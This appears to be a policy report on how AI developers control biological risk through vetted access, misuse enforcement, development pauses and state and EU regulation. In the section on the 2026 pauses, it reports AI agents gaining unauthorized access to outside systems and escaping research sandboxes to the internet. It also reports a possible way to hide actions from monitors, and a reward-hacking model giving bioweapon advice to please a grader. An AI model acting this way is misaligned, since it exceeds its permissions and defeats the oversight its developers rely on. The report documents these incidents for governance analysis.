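| Programme | Who is eligible | What it unlocks | Oversight | Enrolment |
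|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Life Sciences Verification Program | Life scientists at vetted organizations | Mythos 5.2's advanced biology abilities | 30-day data retention by default, with automated review | First participants by August 2026; no number given |
| OpenAI: Rosalind Biodefense | Public-health teams, national laboratories, academic groups, companies and nonprofits with suitable expertise and governance | GPT-Rosalind and later life-science models for defensive work | Monitoring and user controls; OpenAI can narrow or revoke access | No number given |
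| OpenAI: Government Trusted Access | Trusted government partners | OpenAI's most advanced life-science abilities | Authorized users, limited tasks and expert review of results | No number given |
| Google DeepMind: offer to the UK's AI Biosecurity Lab | The laboratory | Possibly Gemini and specialized science models | No terms announced | Not yet in operation |

Without enrolment figures, outsiders can't tell whether a programme reaches most of the scientists who need it or only a few dozen partners, or whether it has grown too large for its staff to supervise. The companies could publish the number of applications, approvals and withdrawals without naming anyone.

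Anthropic's own figures suggest that only a minority of scientific work needs vetted access. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that on a test of scientific research by AI agents, the public version, Fable 5.2, scored 74.6% and the restricted version, Mythos 5.2, scored 75.3%. The company attributes the 0.7-point gap to tasks on which Fable's safeguards intervene. The test covers much more than sensitive biology, so a virologist using Fable would lose much more.

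On a test of designing new proteins that bind to a target, the restricted model Mythos 5.2 scored 85.1%, and the more widely available Opus 5.5 scored 82.6% with its safeguards off. Exempting protein designers from Opus 5.5's safeguards might therefore give them most of what Mythos offers, so a developer needs to vet users who request that exemption as well as those who request access to Mythos.

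Better filters reduce the number of people who have to apply for access, so staff can check each applicant more carefully. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic recorded about 40% fewer biology blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing, and that the company considers the new safeguards equally robust. The people who still have to apply will be the hardest to judge, because their questions are closest to the dangerous ones.

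In October 2026 the UK government announced an AI Biosecurity Lab, an independent nonprofit that will use advanced AI to detect biological threats and speed up work on vaccines and treatments. The government promised £100 million of public money, according to its announcement as reprinted by The St Kitts Nevis Observer. OpenAI will add £100 million in computing and model credits, with access through Rosalind Biodefense, and Anthropic will add up to £100 million in model credits, access and technical support. Google DeepMind will collaborate on research, but it committed only to "look to provide" trusted access to its models.

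A national laboratory can solve some of the problems of vetting. A company in California can't easily judge a small British research group, but the laboratory could check the group, supervise its work on the laboratory's own systems and answer to the companies for any misuse. The announcement doesn't say whether the laboratory may share its access with outside scientists. If it can, the companies will rely on the laboratory's checks instead of their own, which is sensible only if the companies can audit those checks.

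### Specialized biology models

Vetted access is harder to arrange for specialized models that design proteins or predict DNA sequences. University groups build many of these models and publish the weights so that others can check and extend the work. In the survey that Chan and colleagues cite, most of the tools rated potentially dangerous were already fully open. Small academic groups also have no staff to review applications or monitor users.

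Proposals for managed access would usually restrict only the most capable of these tools. A developer could run such a model on a server for registered users, or send the weights to approved laboratories under an agreement not to share them. A developer who sends out the weights cannot see how people use the model, and one careless recipient can permanently end the restriction by leaking them. Hosting is therefore better for a very dangerous tool, though someone has to pay for the computing.

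Google DeepMind has restricted access in two ways with AlphaFold 3, which predicts the structures of proteins and the molecules they interact with. In May 2024 it offered the model only through a website with a daily limit, and published the paper without the code. More than a thousand scientists signed a letter protesting that they could not verify or build on the results. In November 2024 the company released the code and began giving the weights to academic researchers on request. Google DeepMind restricted access partly for commercial reasons, but a developer who restricts a tool for biosecurity reasons should expect the same complaint.

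Many of the scientists who design proteins with AI prefer controls at a later stage, when someone orders synthetic DNA. In a public statement in 2024, a group of them judged that the benefits of current tools far outweighed the potential for harm, and committed to buying synthetic DNA only from companies that screen orders. Screening leaves the software open and applies whichever model someone used. But it depends on DNA companies recognizing a dangerous order, which becomes harder if a model can design a sequence unlike any known threat.

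The researchers are probably right about most of today's tools, which are useful to many people and help an attacker only a little. Their case is weaker for a future tool that could reliably design something new and dangerous. A general-purpose model that can operate such tools also makes them easier to use for people without training in computational biology, so a developer who vets users of a chatbot should consider which outside tools the chatbot can use.

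### Five cases of working scientists

In September 2026 Anthropic published a report on misuse of its models between December 2025 and August 2026. The report includes five cases of research that could have supported the development of biological weapons. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI* reports that the people involved were working scientists and that the company could not say they intended harm. Anthropic banned their accounts. It also counted about 35 research efforts of possible concern over 30 days.

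These cases are a serious problem for any programme that relies on credentials, because a working scientist has the degree, publications and laboratory needed to qualify. The FBI concluded that a scientist at a US Army biodefence laboratory had sent the anthrax letters that killed five people in 2001, though a later scientific review questioned the strength of some of the evidence.

Checks on identity and location might have stopped some of the five cases. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says It Blocked State-Linked Scientists From Using Claude For Bioweapons Research* reported that Anthropic suspected the researchers in each case had links to the government or military of a country where it does not allow its services, or had deliberately hidden who and where they were. The cases test vetting only indirectly, because these scientists got around the company's regional controls instead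 of applying for special access.

One case shows what a purpose check could add. In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* that the proposed work would have altered a virus in ways that affected how it spreads and evades immunity. Singh (2026) adds in *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research* that the application described the researchers as civilians, although the project was linked to a military research institute.

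A reviewer who asked for the project's partners, funders and biosafety approval would have had a fair chance of noticing this. Such checks won't stop every applicant, because a state can produce convincing paperwork, but they give the developer a statement to hold the applicant to. If she has misdescribed her partners or uses the model outside the approved project, the developer can withdraw her access without proving that she meant harm. This is a great advantage when intent is uncertain, as it was in all five cases.

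In another case, a researcher outside the United States exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks, using it to plan studies, analyse data, interpret experiments and write. Anthropic called the research clearly dual-use, and no single message would show which use the researcher intended. A reviewer who can compare weeks of messages with a description of the approved project has much more evidence of intent, particularly if the work has moved beyond that description.

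Anthropic's filter kept this researcher away from its most capable models, so the researcher did the work with weaker ones. The company can fairly count that as a partial success, but someone who exchanges thousands of messages with a weaker model presumably finds it useful. Falling back to a weaker model protects well against novices, who may need everything explained, but less well against scientists, who can fill in the gaps themselves. The developer should test what an expert can do with the fallback model before relying on it.

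Singh reports that the grant application request came through an intermediary platform that resold Claude to people in places where Anthropic does not offer it. When Claude rejected a request, the platform sent it to other companies' more permissive models. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the network, but the operator returned with new identities. One company's vetting therefore protects little unless others apply similar rules. Anthropic shared findings with governments and other AI companies where it thought this appropriate.

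The number of cases seems manageable. If a specialist spent 20 hours on each of 35 research efforts, the work would take 700 hours a month, or four to five full-time staff. A company of Anthropic's size can easily afford that. Finding the efforts among millions of conversations is much harder, and the 35 include only those the company found.

Anthropic may also have cut off people who were working on vaccines. It conceded that the cases showed what its models could do, but didn't show that anyone would ever use the work for a weapon. Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* notes that the report met some scepticism. Acting on suspicion is defensible when the possible harm is so large, but a scientist who loses access this way should be able to appeal to someone outside the team that banned her. The developer should also tell her as much about the reason as it safely can.

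### What vetting costs researchers

The most immediate drawback of vetting is delay. Anthropic designated Mythos 5 as a model needing extra safeguards on 9 June 2026, Mythos 5.1 on 31 August and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, according to its *Covered Models*. New versions arrived 10 to 12 weeks apart. A laboratory that waited three months for approval would have missed a whole version, while competitors already in the programme used it.

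In August Anthropic offered 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions to scientists. It limited biologists and chemists to its Opus models, while scientists in other fields could use Fable without waiting.

Small and foreign laboratories have the most trouble qualifying. A university with a biosafety office, a legal department and an existing contract can answer OpenAI's questions quickly, but a start-up with four employees may have none of the paperwork even if its plans are equally honest. Foreign scientists' access also depends on the US government. When export controls interrupted access to Mythos 5 in 2026, Anthropic restored it for a set of US organizations after the government approved. A laboratory in a poor country that is the first to encounter a new outbreak may wait longest for permission to use the best model to study it.

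Developers can reduce this unfairness by letting larger institutions sponsor smaller ones, or by accepting checks that a national body has already made. They could also approve some public-health laboratories in advance, so that those laboratories don't have to apply during an epidemic. But sponsors have to take responsibility for the people they bring in, or sponsorship becomes another way to pass access on.

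Privacy is a particular concern in biology because conversations may include unpublished results, a patentable molecule or patient information. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security*, an analysis from June 2026, warned that using one of these models overrode any agreement not to retain data and that customers could not opt out. Anthropic said it would use the data only for safety and not to train new models.

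Anthropic has since loosened the rule. Eligible businesses can temporarily use the Fable models without retention. For Mythos 5.2, only some customers of the cybersecurity programme can keep such an arrangement. Anthropic is also introducing a system that runs the same automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own cloud. This could solve much of the privacy problem, but reviewers may find it harder to investigate a suspicious user if her own institution controls the evidence. The developer should keep its own copy of the data when the institution itself might misuse the model.

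Vetting also gives private companies a great deal of power over science. Anthropic decides who may use its best model for biology while pursuing a drug programme of its own. Business Standard reported that it has built a laboratory for physical experiments in the San Francisco Bay Area, though a spokesperson said that the laboratory was not specifically for drug discovery. Anthropic has also bought the biotechnology start-up Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock. A biotechnology company that applies for access therefore has to describe its plans to a possible competitor, which may then reject the application or see the company's work.

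There is no evidence that Anthropic has abused this position, but applicants should not have to rely on its good behaviour. An outside panel could decide applications under published criteria, and the company could bar its drug researchers from seeing the applications. The UK laboratory doesn't remove the dependence, because up to two-thirds of its announced £300 million comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, much of it as credits for their own models. The laboratory therefore has a strong reason to stay on good terms with both companies.

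### When vetting is better than blocking everyone

Vetted access is better than a general block when an ability has substantial legitimate uses and the people who need it are few enough to check. Advanced work on viral proteins is a good example, because blocking it for everyone would lose all the benefit, including work on vaccines, while allowing a few hundred supervised users would add only a small risk. The developer should still block detailed help that is useful almost exclusively for weapons, even for vetted users, because a real scientist loses little without it and a single bad approval could be disastrous.

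OpenAI also argues for vetting on the grounds that defenders should have the strongest tools before less responsible people get similar ones. This is persuasive for quick tasks, such as interpreting a genetic sequence from a new outbreak, but weaker for vaccines. OpenAI itself points out that progress in biology depends on laboratories, materials and manufacturing, all of which take time. SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months, which is less time than Anthropic needed to open its programme to applications. A developer that wants to give defenders a head start should therefore have its programme ready on the day it releases the model.

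A developer that can't yet monitor its users should keep the block in place while it builds that ability. It can start with a small group of laboratories whose work it understands and add others as it learns what their normal use looks like. If nobody can tell honest use from dangerous use even with weeks of records, neither credentials nor monitoring offers much protection, and the developer has to decide whether the model should be available at all.

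## Holding back a release and pausing development

A developer that keeps a dangerous model from the public may still use it internally and train a stronger one. Stopping release, internal use and training address different dangers, though people tend to call any of them a pause.

### Four ways to stop

| What the developer does | Biological danger it reduces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
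| Delays the public release | Misuse by customers | Theft of the model; misuse by staff |
| Limits use inside the company | Misuse by staff, or by AI agents working for them | Theft of the model |
| Stops one training run | A stronger model that would be dangerous if stolen or used internally | Theft or misuse of copies already saved; another run that reaches the same ability |
| Stops work on all more capable models | Any more dangerous successor | Theft or misuse of existing models; progress at other companies |

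Delaying a release prevents misuse by customers because nobody outside the company can use the model. It also gives the developer time to train a filter or set up vetted access. Anthropic instead released Fable 5 early behind a broad filter. But a delay doesn't prevent theft of the model's weights. If thieves have a 1% chance of stealing them each month, their chance over six months is about 6%, whether or not the company has released the model.

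Limits on internal use matter because staff may work with versions of the model that have fewer safeguards than the public one. In May 2025 Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its ASL-3 security has to stop. It reasoned that the danger at that level came from large numbers of people using an unprotected model, so the few employees able to steal it added little risk. That reasoning is sensible if the worry is novices, but much less convincing for novel weapons, which a single skilled team could develop with a stolen copy.

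A training pause matters when the next version would be dangerous even if the developer never released it. Developers save copies of a model throughout training, and those copies remain after training stops, so the pause has to start before the model gains the dangerous ability. If it starts later, the developer must also lock away or delete the saved copies.

Stopping all work on more capable models makes sense if every likely successor would have the same problem, for instance because the company's security could not stop a hostile state from stealing them. If only one training run is a concern, perhaps because of the biology data in it, pausing everything else sacrifices a lot for little added safety.

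### OpenAI's rule for Critical models

OpenAI's framework has two biological thresholds, High and Critical. At High, the company may continue development under adequate security, but it can't release the model until its misuse safeguards are ready. At Critical, OpenAI promises to "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

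OpenAI's framework is better read as requiring the company both to write down the safeguard standard and to have working safeguards before it resumes development. The word "specified", read alone, would require only the written standard, but the framework also requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development, whatever the company's release plans. These requirements cover models that OpenAI forecasts will reach Critical as well as those that already have.

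An internal group of senior staff recommends what to do, and OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the advice, with oversight from a board committee. The group tries to make its recommendations as targeted and non-disruptive as possible, so it would probably favour a partial pause over a complete one. OpenAI may relax its requirements if it confirms that a rival has a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk, and remain more protective than the rival.

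OpenAI first applied the Critical rule in cybersecurity. In August 2026 it found that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, and that it had voluntarily told the White House about the delay. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was the company's first model to reach the threshold. By then OpenAI considered the safeguards good enough for release, and it had restarted its largest training run four days earlier.

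OpenAI was right to act on preliminary evidence, because conclusive evidence may come only after training has finished. But it delayed only parts of Astra's development and continued smaller training runs under stricter controls, which fell short of the complete stop that "halt further development" could be read to mean. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August 2026 it was still planning the revision.

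### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic presented its original policy, from September 2023, as a public commitment not to train or release models that could cause catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to pause.

The pledge always had an exception. According to GovAI, the first version allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, widened the exception considerably, allowing the company to lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections.

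Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic now promises to delay in two situations, both of which depend on its competitors. If it clearly leads the field, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all relevant competitors can make such an argument for their own models, it will delay until its protections are at least as good as theirs.

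Both promises apply only to what Anthropic calls "highly capable" models, which it defines by their ability to automate AI research. A model could cross both of the company's biological thresholds without triggering either promise. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but whether to pause after a biological finding is now entirely up to the company.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is competition. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare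 for.

Another reason is that a pledge to pause at a threshold is hard to apply when nobody can tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic describes a "zone of ambiguity" in biology, where its models pass most of the quick tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low but cannot show that it is high either. GovAI adds that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could lead to very costly measures or a pause.

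The old policy might also have required a very long pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite at Anthropic and explained it in a personal essay, wrote that the company's leaders saw a reasonable chance of models reaching the upper thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to protect such models from state-backed attackers by then without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either alone. He also wrote that a substantial voluntary pause had never been a core goal of such policies.

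Many people had understood the pledge differently. In the LessWrong discussion of Karnofsky's essay, one commenter wrote that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He argued that a company hasn't committed to pausing if it can change the commitment at any time. Another commenter said that people had made career decisions because of the pledge. Karnofsky replied that there was probably some truth in such claims, but that he had seen few specifics about who had promised what. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also treats the change as a question of trust.

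GovAI's analysts first reacted negatively, mainly because they thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. Anthropic would have faced much more scrutiny for breaking a public pledge than for reporting that a model's risk is too high and justifying its release anyway. The analysts became more positive on closer reading, mainly because the new policy adds regular public risk reports and a published list of safety goals. They worried less than others about the loss of the pledge itself, partly because they already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause. They would rather the company be honest about this than make a promise it would not keep, but they fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises.

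A pledge that a company can delete is weak, as critics say, but it can still affect what the company does. Karnofsky believes the old policy led Anthropic to make its models much harder to misuse for weapons than it otherwise would have, because many departments had to cooperate to meet a clear standard. That pressure remains for the ASL-3 protections. For novel weapons, Anthropic recommends stronger protections to the whole industry, but its policy no longer requires the company to hold back a model that lacks them.

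### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to real computer systems in three incidents. Both companies paused some of their work. Most of the training they paused was reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results.

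| Company | What stopped | For how long | What came before the restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July incident | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release | Two weeks | More secure research systems and wider monitoring |
| OpenAI, until 28 August | Its largest planned training run | More than two weeks | New safety and security requirements for the run |
| Anthropic, after its own incidents | Higher-risk training environments; cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | Several weeks for the training environments | A new classifier that detects attempts to escape; manual review of some environments |
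| OpenAI, September to October | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days | Attempts by AI agents to break out, followed by repairs |

All of these pauses followed security or alignment problems (alignment means making a model behave as its developer intends), and none followed a biological evaluation. After their biological findings on Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT agent and Fable 5, the two companies released the models with extra protections. The 2026 pauses show how a company stops and restarts its work, but they are little help in predicting whether one would stop because of a biological risk.

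People use the word "pause" loosely. In mid-August, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest risk report. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some of its training for several weeks. Both statements can be true, because stopping the riskiest parts of a training programme is a much smaller step than stopping work on a model.

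The companies kept working during these pauses. OpenAI ran smaller training runs and tests while its largest run was on hold, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It reviewed its paused projects one by one and moved safety research to the new, more secure systems first. Such work makes a pause less wasteful, although OpenAI still reported "great cost and delays" to its research.

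The company did not publish a total, but it estimated that the new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the model use it monitors. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reported an added burden of 20% on parts of training. The company will need this extra computing power long after the pause. If monitored work needs 1,000 processors, for example, the company needs another 200 for as long as the monitoring lasts.

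Two efforts at Anthropic earlier in the year give some idea of how many staff a serious pause requires. In April it froze all changes to its training environments for about a month, found problems in more than 10% of those in use, and required every repaired environment to pass a new review. In a separate effort that began that month, it moved roughly 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before returning to its normal work, and most had done so by early summer.

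OpenAI's tests for restarting training were less convincing than its pauses. Its August improvements included stronger barriers between risky work and the internet, but in September, about three weeks after the largest run had restarted, a research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. OpenAI paused again, and this time it had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after 11-day pause* reported that the agents found previously unknown flaws and reached the live internet. OpenAI made repairs and resumed training on 1 October.

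OpenAI attacked its own defences, which is a much better test than checking a list of planned improvements, but it also set the test, ran it and judged the result. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reported that METR and Redwood Research, another safety organization, had found further weaknesses in a pilot review earlier that year. One weakness could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the company's monitors. OpenAI told the reviewers that it had repaired every weakness affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. Anthropic found a similar problem in its own reviews, where staff had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings and left flawed environments in training.

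A pause over biological risk would probably last much longer than any of these. Engineers can find a flaw in a security system, fix it and test the fix within days. Pausing doesn't remove a model's knowledge of biology, so the developer has to use the time to build a filter, strengthen its security or train a different model. If it wants better evidence about the danger, it may have to wait months for a laboratory trial like the one by Hong and colleagues.

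Pausing development over security or alignment problems may still reduce biological risk indirectly. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that rewarded cheating. In simulated tests, the model was willing to satisfy a grader by giving advice about making biological weapons. A developer that finds such flaws in its training environments should therefore check whether they have weakened the model's biological safeguards.

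### How two pauses in the life sciences ended

Biologists have paused risky research for much longer than any AI company. In January 2012, 39 influenza researchers announced a voluntary 60-day halt to work on how H5N1 bird flu might spread between mammals. Two teams had done experiments that many people considered dangerous, and the researchers wanted time to explain the benefits of the work and let governments review their rules.

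The researchers ended the halt in January 2013, after about a year, arguing that they had achieved its aims and that several countries had settled the conditions for such work. Scientists in countries that had not yet done so, and those with US funding, were to keep waiting. The researchers had started the pause themselves and did not need any outside body's agreement to end it.

The US government imposed the second pause in October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories. It stopped new funding for some gain-of-function research on influenza and the coronavirus diseases SARS and MERS, and asked researchers who already had funding to stop voluntarily. The pause initially affected 21 projects, but officials later exempted ten. It ended in December 2017, when the government introduced a special review for proposed research of this kind.

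Both pauses ended when enough new rules were in place to decide on individual projects, not when someone had shown that the research was safe. Such rules could be a realistic goal for AI too, because a developer may never be able to prove that a capable model is harmless. The danger is that a formal review procedure can still approve nearly everything.

Officials drew the 2014 pause so broadly that they later exempted some of the work it covered, and researchers lost time while officials decided what should continue. A developer that pauses all biology-related training would face the same problem with vaccine research, or with experiments designed to make its models safer.

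These pauses had advantages that an AI pause would lack. The H5N1 researchers were a small group who knew one another and depended on public funders and scientific journals. The government could enforce its own pause by withholding research funding. Only a few companies build the most capable AI models, which makes an agreement easier to imagine. But they compete for customers and investors, and they don't depend on research grants.

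### A coordinated pause, step by step

In *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose a way for competing developers to stop together. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside evaluators, test the most capable models for dangerous abilities.
2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
3. The other developers learn of the finding and pause related work.
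4. The developers analyse the dangerous ability and put safety measures in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets agreed safety thresholds.

Suppose company A finds that its new model can help a skilled team design a novel weapon. Company A pauses training and informs companies B and C, which pause their own training runs that are of similar size or use similar biology data. The companies then work on safeguards, and each resumes training once it passes the agreed test. Company A falls much less far behind its competitors than it would by pausing alone, so it has less reason to hide the finding.

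Alaga and Schuett describe four versions of coordinated pausing. In the loosest, pausing is voluntary and depends on public pressure. In a stricter version, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions. In another, they all use the same auditor and agree to pause if any of their models fails the auditor's tests. In the last, the law requires developers to test their models and to pause if a model fails.

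Competition law is a serious obstacle to pauses that rely on private agreements between companies. Antitrust rules generally forbid competitors to agree to limit production or delay products, because such agreements usually harm customers. An agreement by the three largest AI companies to pause development would be of this kind, even if the motive were safety. The companies would also have to exchange information about unreleased models, which could help them coordinate prices or release dates.

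The companies could reduce this risk by keeping the agreement narrow and letting an independent auditor handle the confidential results. The auditor could tell companies B and C only that a certain kind of training must stop, without revealing company A's plans. Withholding the details would also help biosecurity, because a detailed description of a dangerous ability could show others how to reproduce it. Explicit government permission for the agreement would be safer still, and a legal requirement would largely remove the problem.

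A pause in development is hard to verify. A company could announce one and carry on training in a data centre that nobody inspects, or describe the training as research on something else. It could also avoid having to pause by testing its models too superficially to detect dangerous capabilities. Inspectors would need records of how the company uses its computing power, access to unreleased models and the right to repeat the tests. Even then, they would struggle to detect small experiments that improve training methods, which could make the next large model more powerful.

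In August 2026, Anthropic called for a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" across the industry as soon as possible, and said that some of its senior leaders had signed a letter asking for more coordination. Its own safety policy is based on the assumption that no such mechanism exists yet. Until one does, a developer that finds a serious biological risk in its model has to decide whether to pause alone.

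### Whether a lone pause only cedes ground

The argument against one company pausing alone is that a less careful company will develop the same dangerous capability anyway. This is especially relevant to biology because SecureBio estimates that closed models lead open-weight ones by only about four months. If a company pauses for longer than that, people may already be able to download an equally capable model.

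A pause can still reduce risk even if a rival later releases a similar model. Suppose a company's new model would add a 0.1% chance of a serious attack each month, and a careless rival will release a similar model in four months that adds 1% a month. By waiting those four months, the company avoids about 0.4 percentage points of risk, and the risk from the rival's model stays the same.

The pause can do more harm than good only if it makes the rival's model arrive sooner or become more dangerous. In the same example, suppose the company's safety research would have reduced the rival's added risk from 1% to 0.9% a month, and the pause prevents this for a year. The loss is about 1.2 percentage points, three times the gain. The dispute is largely about whether such effects are real and how large they are, and nobody has measured them.

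Companies have an interest in believing that the effects are large. Each can see itself as the responsible developer whose absence would make the world less safe. Axios also noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic's argument may still be correct, but a company that relies on it should explain which safety work the pause would prevent and why that work needs a more capable model.

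Whether a company can pause alone also depends on how long the pause lasts. The heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators, according to Semafor. OpenAI then slowed down for two weeks without waiting for its competitors, and kept its largest run on hold for longer. It still planned to release Astra soon afterwards. This is good evidence that a leading company can pause alone for a few weeks, but not much evidence about whether it could do so for a year.

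A pause could also persuade others to act. GovAI's analysts believe a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, since companies do not give up revenue lightly. Karnofsky is more doubtful. As long as the evidence is ambiguous, he expects most people to see a pause by one company as crying wolf, which could make later warnings less effective. But he accepts that pausing alone to "sound the alarm" might one day be the best option.

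His doubt seems justified for biology findings like those of 2025, when Anthropic and OpenAI could not say whether their models had reached the threshold. It would be much less justified if a controlled trial found that a model greatly increased what skilled teams could do. A developer that expects to face this decision should fund such trials early, because a pause backed by strong evidence is more likely to influence governments and competitors.

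A company can pause only part of its development. It can stop training runs that use specialized biology data and continue developing models for programming or office work. It would lose some scientific customers but keep its place in the industry. This works only if the company can separate the dangerous ability from general skill, which becomes harder as models improve.

When OpenAI announced its August measures, its chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, told reporters that the company also had to prepare for the same kind of development elsewhere, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). For biology, that preparation includes better screening of DNA orders, earlier detection of outbreaks and faster vaccine production. A pause that delays a dangerous ability by a few months is worth more if others use that time to strengthen these defences.

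### What to put in writing

A company is likely to make poor decisions about a pause if it first discusses the terms after a bad result, with a launch date approaching. It should agree beforehand on the trigger, the scope, the work to be done and the restart test. The table gives an example for a model that may help skilled teams develop novel weapons.

| Point | Too vague | Specific enough to use |
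|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "The model poses unacceptable biological risk" | Outside experts cannot rule out that the model has reached the upper threshold, or forecasts put the next version above it |
| Scope | "We will pause frontier development" | A list of the training runs, saved copies and internal uses that stop, and of the safety work that continues |
| Work | "We will improve our safeguards" | Named tasks, such as a new filter, stronger security for the weights and a repeat evaluation, each with staff and a deadline |
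| Restart test | "We will resume when we are confident" | A required result on a test chosen in advance, run by people outside the development team, with a named person who approves the restart |

A company should begin a pause on preliminary evidence, because if it waits for proof it may complete the training run it meant to stop. OpenAI slowed Astra's development more than three weeks before it confirmed that the model was Critical. To limit the damage from a false alarm, the first pause should be short and narrow, and the company should require stronger evidence to extend or widen it.

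The document setting out a pause should describe its scope in the most detail, because gaps can leave the main danger untouched. It should specify who may still use the existing model and where saved copies will be kept. It should also cover other ways of reaching the same ability, such as further training of an older model. Work on safeguards usually requires some access to the dangerous model, so the document should allow that under close supervision.

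The developer should choose outside reviewers for the restart test before the pause begins, and give them enough access to repeat the important checks. The reviewers should try to defeat the new safeguards, not only read about them. If the developer would restart early if a competitor released a similar model, it should say so at the outset and state what evidence of the release it would accept, because otherwise almost any rumour about a rival could end the pause.

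A pause also needs a review date and a rule for what happens if the work isn't finished by then. The H5N1 researchers announced a 60-day pause and stopped for a year, which was possible because they had no product to launch. A company under commercial pressure is more likely to restart on the planned date whatever the results. The written terms should therefore keep the pause in force until the model passes the test, and require the board to publicly explain any decision to restart without a pass.

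## What regulators can require or order

Governments can require the developer of a dangerous model to disclose what it found or to add safeguards. They can also restrict who may use the model or order it off the market. Laws in California, New York and Illinois mostly require disclosure. The European Union can also require safeguards or order a model off the market. The US federal government has no licensing system for AI models, but in June 2026 it used export controls to cut off access to two of them.

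| Law | Can it stop a release? | Who decides | How fast | Highest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | No | The Attorney General sues; a court sets the penalty | Risk summary due by release; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million per violation |
| New York, RAISE Act | Not on safety grounds | The Attorney General sues | Incident reports within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
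| Illinois, SB 315 | Only if the developer has not filed a disclosure statement | The Attorney General sues; a state agency handles the statements | Incident reports within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU AI Act | Yes | The European Commission | Safety report normally due by release; no fixed time for a withdrawal | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
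| US export controls | Yes, for foreign nationals | The Department of Commerce | Within hours in June 2026 | Up to $1 million and 20 years in prison for a deliberate violation |

### Disclosure under the state laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 calculations. Its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they set capability thresholds and choose safeguards. When they release a model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessments and the results. They must also send the state's emergency services office a confidential summary of the risks from using their models internally, normally every three months.

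SB 53 covers expert-level help with a biological weapon if that help could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. It excludes information that people can already find elsewhere in substantially similar form. This could be a large gap in biology, where a model may help mainly by finding and explaining published research. A developer could argue that the law doesn't cover such help, although advice on why a particular experiment failed is hard to describe as public information.

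A bad test result does not count as an incident under SB 53. A developer that discovers before release that its model could help make a biological weapon must summarize the finding when it releases the model, but doesn't have to alert the state within 15 days. The theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists amendments that limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm and cut the highest penalty from $10 million to $1 million. Requiring reports only after actual harm is a poor rule for biological risk, because thieves might need months to make use of a stolen model, and a warning would be most useful during that time.

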